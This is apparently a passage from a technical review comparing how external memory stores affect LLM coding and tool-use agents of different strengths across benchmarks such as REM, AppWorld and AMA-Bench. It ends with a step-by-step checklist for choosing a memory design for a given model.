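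The fifth model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, doesn't fit the pattern. It was by far the weakest without memory, and it gained the most, 19.4 points. The models in this comparison also differ in more than size. The encoder that compresses the runs is built from the agent's own model, so a larger agent gets a larger encoder, and the past runs given to the 32B model were its own. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, the weaker of the two models tested gained more. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 3.9% to 8.9%, and Qwen3-VL-8B from 18.1% to 20.9%.

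The same memory store can help larger models on one benchmark and the smallest model on another. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a set of skills that a mid-sized model developed and other models used unchanged. On the benchmark SkillFlow, the smallest model gained nothing, while the two largest open models gained 16.6 and 13.5 points. On the retail tasks of τ²-Bench, the smallest model gained 13.4 points, while three larger ones showed no measurable gain.

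Some researchers recommend a more elaborate memory store for a stronger model, but the results in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (Terranova, Ross and Birch, 2025) only partly support this. The paper tested giving models reflections on questions they had already answered, alongside a search of the conversation. On LoCoMo questions that combine several facts, the reflections raised GPT-4o mini's score for matching the correct answer from 31.8 to 40.7 but lowered the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's score from 8.3 to 6.5. However, with GPT-4o mini, the strongest model tested, A-MEM's linked notes did worse than the plain search on all five types of question.

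### REM: when memory costs the strongest models

*REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, October 2026) provides the clearest case of harm to strong models. Its coding agents work on 99 bugs with access to a pool of 300 past runs supplied by the benchmark. REM condenses each run into a document of about 270 tokens that covers where the fault was, what caused it, how the agent fixed it and how to test the fix. The agent reads the most relevant document before it starts. In the full version, it also sees the old run's edits once, after its own fix first fails a test.

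They repeated the test with five Claude models. The table gives the number of bugs fixed. "Correct document" means the one the benchmark labels as related to the task. The last column shows how the retrieved document changed the price-weighted number of tokens used per task.

| Backbone model | No memory | Retrieved document | Full REM | Correct document | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
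| Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 24 | 21 | 23 | −14% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 23 | 27 | 27 | 26 | −17% |
| Opus 4.6 | 31 | 32 | 31 | 32 | −18% |
| Opus 4.8 | 47 | 39 | 40 | 42 | +8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 52 | 50 | 47 | 50 | −1% |

The three weaker models gained one to four points from the retrieved document, but Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4% and Sonnet 5 from 52.5% to 50.5%. Bad retrieval can't fully explain these drops, because both strong models also scored below their baselines when given the correct document. Chen and colleagues suggest that the document helps orient a moderately capable agent, but displaces the reasoning of an agent that would have found the fault by itself.

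They ran each model only once in this comparison, which is weak evidence for such a striking claim. When they ran Sonnet 4.5 three times, its gain from the document shrank from four points to two. Opus 4.8's net loss of eight tasks would be significant at the 5% level only if no more than 12 tasks changed outcome. Both strong models did worse with every version of the memory than with no memory, but all the comparisons for each model use the same baseline run, so a lucky baseline would make every version look harmful.

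The token counts are more persuasive. With the document, the three weaker models used 14% to 18% fewer tokens, while the two strong ones used almost as many as without it, which is what we would expect if the strong models didn't need help finding the fault.

Chen and colleagues describe a "capability band" in which memory helps. Their results show an upper limit to this band, but a lower limit only with the full version. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, gained as much from the document as any other model, but its gain fell from four tasks to one with the full version. Chen and colleagues suggest that a weak agent copies another run's edits when it should adapt them.

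### How much memory each model can use

Jayaram and colleagues published a more favourable result for strong models a month later. Each model attempted AppWorld's training and development tasks and wrote one to three lessons about every attempt. The program then merged lessons that gave the same advice into guidelines. The table shows the percentage of the 168 test tasks (164 for Gemma-4-31B) that each model solved when the prompt contained every guideline.

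| Backbone model | No memory | All guidelines | Number of guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 95.2 | 207 |
| GLM-5 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 89.3 | 191 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4 | 64.6 | 87 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9 | 51.2 | 199 |

The paper's main conclusion is that the right amount of memory depends on the model. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved with every increase, from 12 guidelines to 191. The weak gpt-oss-120b did best with about 29 guidelines, chosen for how many lessons supported them and how well they fitted the task. With these it solved 55.4% of tasks, seven tasks more than with all 199 guidelines.

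DeepSeek's overall gain of 16 tasks is solid, but the finding about the weak model is less certain. Jayaram and colleagues treat differences of fewer than about five tasks as noise, and they chose the best of four settings on the test tasks, which inflates that setting's lead. When they gave gpt-oss-120b the entire playbook that ACE had built, it solved 54.8%, practically the same as with the 29 guidelines, but used nearly seven times as many tokens. A small set of guidelines therefore saves tokens for a weak model, but it isn't certain that a large set hurts its performance.

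The five gains don't change steadily with model strength. Jayaram and colleagues call Gemma-4-31B too weak to apply its memory, but gpt-oss-120b gained the most, even though it was much weaker than Gemma when neither had memory. Solving tasks evidently takes different skills from writing and following good advice.

A peak does appear in the middle when the tasks are sorted by difficulty. The table shows how many tasks each agent failed without memory and how many more it solved with its best setting.

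| Difficulty | gpt-oss-120b: failed | gpt-oss-120b: extra solved | DeepSeek-V3.2: failed | DeepSeek-V3.2: extra solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 19 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Medium | 31 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Hard | 51 | 8 | 21 | 7 |

The weak model recovered almost half of the easy tasks it had failed and about a sixth of the hard ones. The stronger model recovered nearly all of the medium tasks it had failed and a third of the hard ones. Memory helped most with tasks just beyond what the agent could already do, and which tasks those are depends on the model.

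### Why the results for strong models differ

GPT-5.5's gain of 2.9 points is about five tasks, which is at the noise level, and Opus 4.8's loss in REM comes from a single run. Memory may have made no real difference to either model. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) similarly found near-zero differences between agents with memory from related research tasks and agents with no memory, for both Opus and GPT-5.6-Sol, though on only four tasks.

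A second experiment by Jayaram and colleagues, in IBM's own assistant, CUGA, gives better evidence that a strong agent can gain from memory. With GLM-5.3-Flash, CUGA solved 87.8% of the AppWorld tasks without memory and 93.2% with all 164 of its guidelines. The researchers ran each version twice, and the lower score with memory was almost five points above the higher score without it. The 29 best-supported guidelines alone made no clear difference. Hippo also helped an agent that already solved most of SWE-bench Verified.

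If both REM's losses and CUGA's gains are real, a likely reason for the difference is what each store contains. One AppWorld guideline was to keep loading pages of results until a page had fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it mistook the first page for the last and stopped. Even a strong model can't deduce that default and has to look it up, find out by failing or read it in a note. A REM document describes how an agent fixed a different bug in the same code, but a strong model can often get what it needs from the code itself.

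The agents' memories also came from different sources. The AppWorld agents read advice drawn from their own mistakes, while the Claude models all read documents from one shared pool. A weaker agent's account of where it looked and what it changed may describe a worse approach than a stronger model would take on its own.

In the simple model Gain = g × s, REM's benefit turns negative somewhere between 31% and 47%, which would make r more than half of g. CUGA's guidelines still helped at 88%, which would make r less than an eighth of g. A strong model can therefore benefit from a memory store, but only if the store seldom misleads it.

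### A larger model or a better memory design

On AMA-Bench, a benchmark of questions about recorded agent runs, memory design seems to matter far more than model size. Moving from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 points across the memory systems, while the systems differed by up to 45 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that memory design is the main bottleneck.

This compares an average with a range that includes systems so poor that a developer would do better without them. Model size mattered more when the model just read the transcript. The table gives accuracy in percent.

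| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 41.1 | 51.8 | +10.7 |
| AMA-Agent | 48.1 | 56.3 | +8.2 |
| MemoryBank | 26.5 | 34.2 | +7.7 |
| HippoRAG2 | 38.4 | 43.8 | +5.4 |
| A-MEM | 35.0 | 32.1 | −2.9 |
| Mem0 | 27.7 | 21.0 | −6.7 |

A better model can't use a detail that the store has dropped, which would explain why the larger model gained less from some stores than from the transcript. AMA-Agent on the 8B model scored 48.1%, beating the 14B model reading the transcript (46.6%) but not the 32B model. As with ReMe, a good memory design helped about as much as moving up one model size.

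Switching to a much stronger model helped more than any memory system did. GPT-5.2 answered 72.3% of the questions from the plain transcript, compared with 57.2% for the best memory system on Qwen3-32B. Part of that lead comes from GPT-5.2's larger context window, which holds 400,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B was limited to 32,768, so the program had to cut the middle out of longer runs.

### Letting another model write the memory

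If a weak model writes poor lessons, a stronger one can write them instead. Cao and colleagues kept Qwen3-8B as the agent on BFCL and changed only which model wrote the lessons in its frozen store. The agent succeeded in 40.3% of attempts without memory, 44.5% with its own lessons, 46.3% with lessons by the 14B model and 47.8% with lessons by the 32B model. Almost half of the final gain came from using the 32B model's lessons instead of the agent's own. This takes only modest extra compute, since the larger model runs only while the store is being built.

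Other tests also found that memory written by one model can help another. In *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026), memories written by a 122-billion-parameter model raised a 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the RoboSpatial benchmark from 54.1% to 63.5%. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) reports that memory from another model often works better than no memory, although in some settings it works worse than the model's own. Moving memory to a different dataset hurt performance more than moving it to a different model.

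A model that writes notes for other models may leave out what it does by habit. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), notes by GPT-6-Astra on controlling a robot improved the performance of other models. But GPT-6-Astra always closed the gripper fully on an object before lifting it, so it never had reason to write that down, and models that lacked the habit didn't learn it from the notes.

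Memory written by a weaker model can help a stronger one when it holds procedures. A mid-sized model developed the skills tested on SkillFlow and τ²-Bench. On one benchmark, they raised its score by 23.3 points to 81.4%, and the strongest model that borrowed them reached 87.9%. Opus 5.5 did badly with GPT-4o-mini's fact store in Peng's test, probably because even a strong model can't guess a missing date, though it can fill in a missing step of a procedure. Mostly procedures carry over in coding, too. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) attributes only 5.5% of the gains from memories of other kinds of coding task to specific algorithms. Most of the rest came from working habits, such as making small changes and writing one's own tests.

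### Choosing for a particular model

Neither a model's size nor its success rate without external memory reliably predicts how adding that memory will affect its performance, so a developer has to measure the effect on the intended model.

1. Run the agent without memory at least three times on the same tasks, using the best available prompt. Weak models may have the most to gain at this stage, as Llama-3.1-8B did in the original ReflAct experiment. Sort the tasks into those that the agent always solves, sometimes solves and never solves.
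2. Take some of the tasks it never solves and write the missing lesson into the prompt by hand. If the agent then succeeds, a store could help. If it still fails, it can't carry out the advice, and a stronger model is the better investment.
3. Price the next larger model without memory. In the tests of ReMe and AMA-Agent, a good store was worth about one step in size, so a larger model that costs little more may be the simpler option.
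4. For a weak model, begin with 20 to 30 lessons selected for the task and have a stronger model write them. Compare this with no lessons and with the full set on tasks kept apart from the final test.
5. For a strong model, store what it can't work out for itself, such as undocumented defaults, local rules and fixes that have already failed. Leave out general advice and accounts of how another agent solved a similar problem, unless a test shows that they help.
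6. Check the tasks that the agent always solves for failures beyond the rerun rate, especially with a strong model.
7. Repeat the comparison whenever the model changes. Have the new model write its own lessons from the raw runs, and include a version with no store at all, since the upgrade may have made the old lessons unnecessary.
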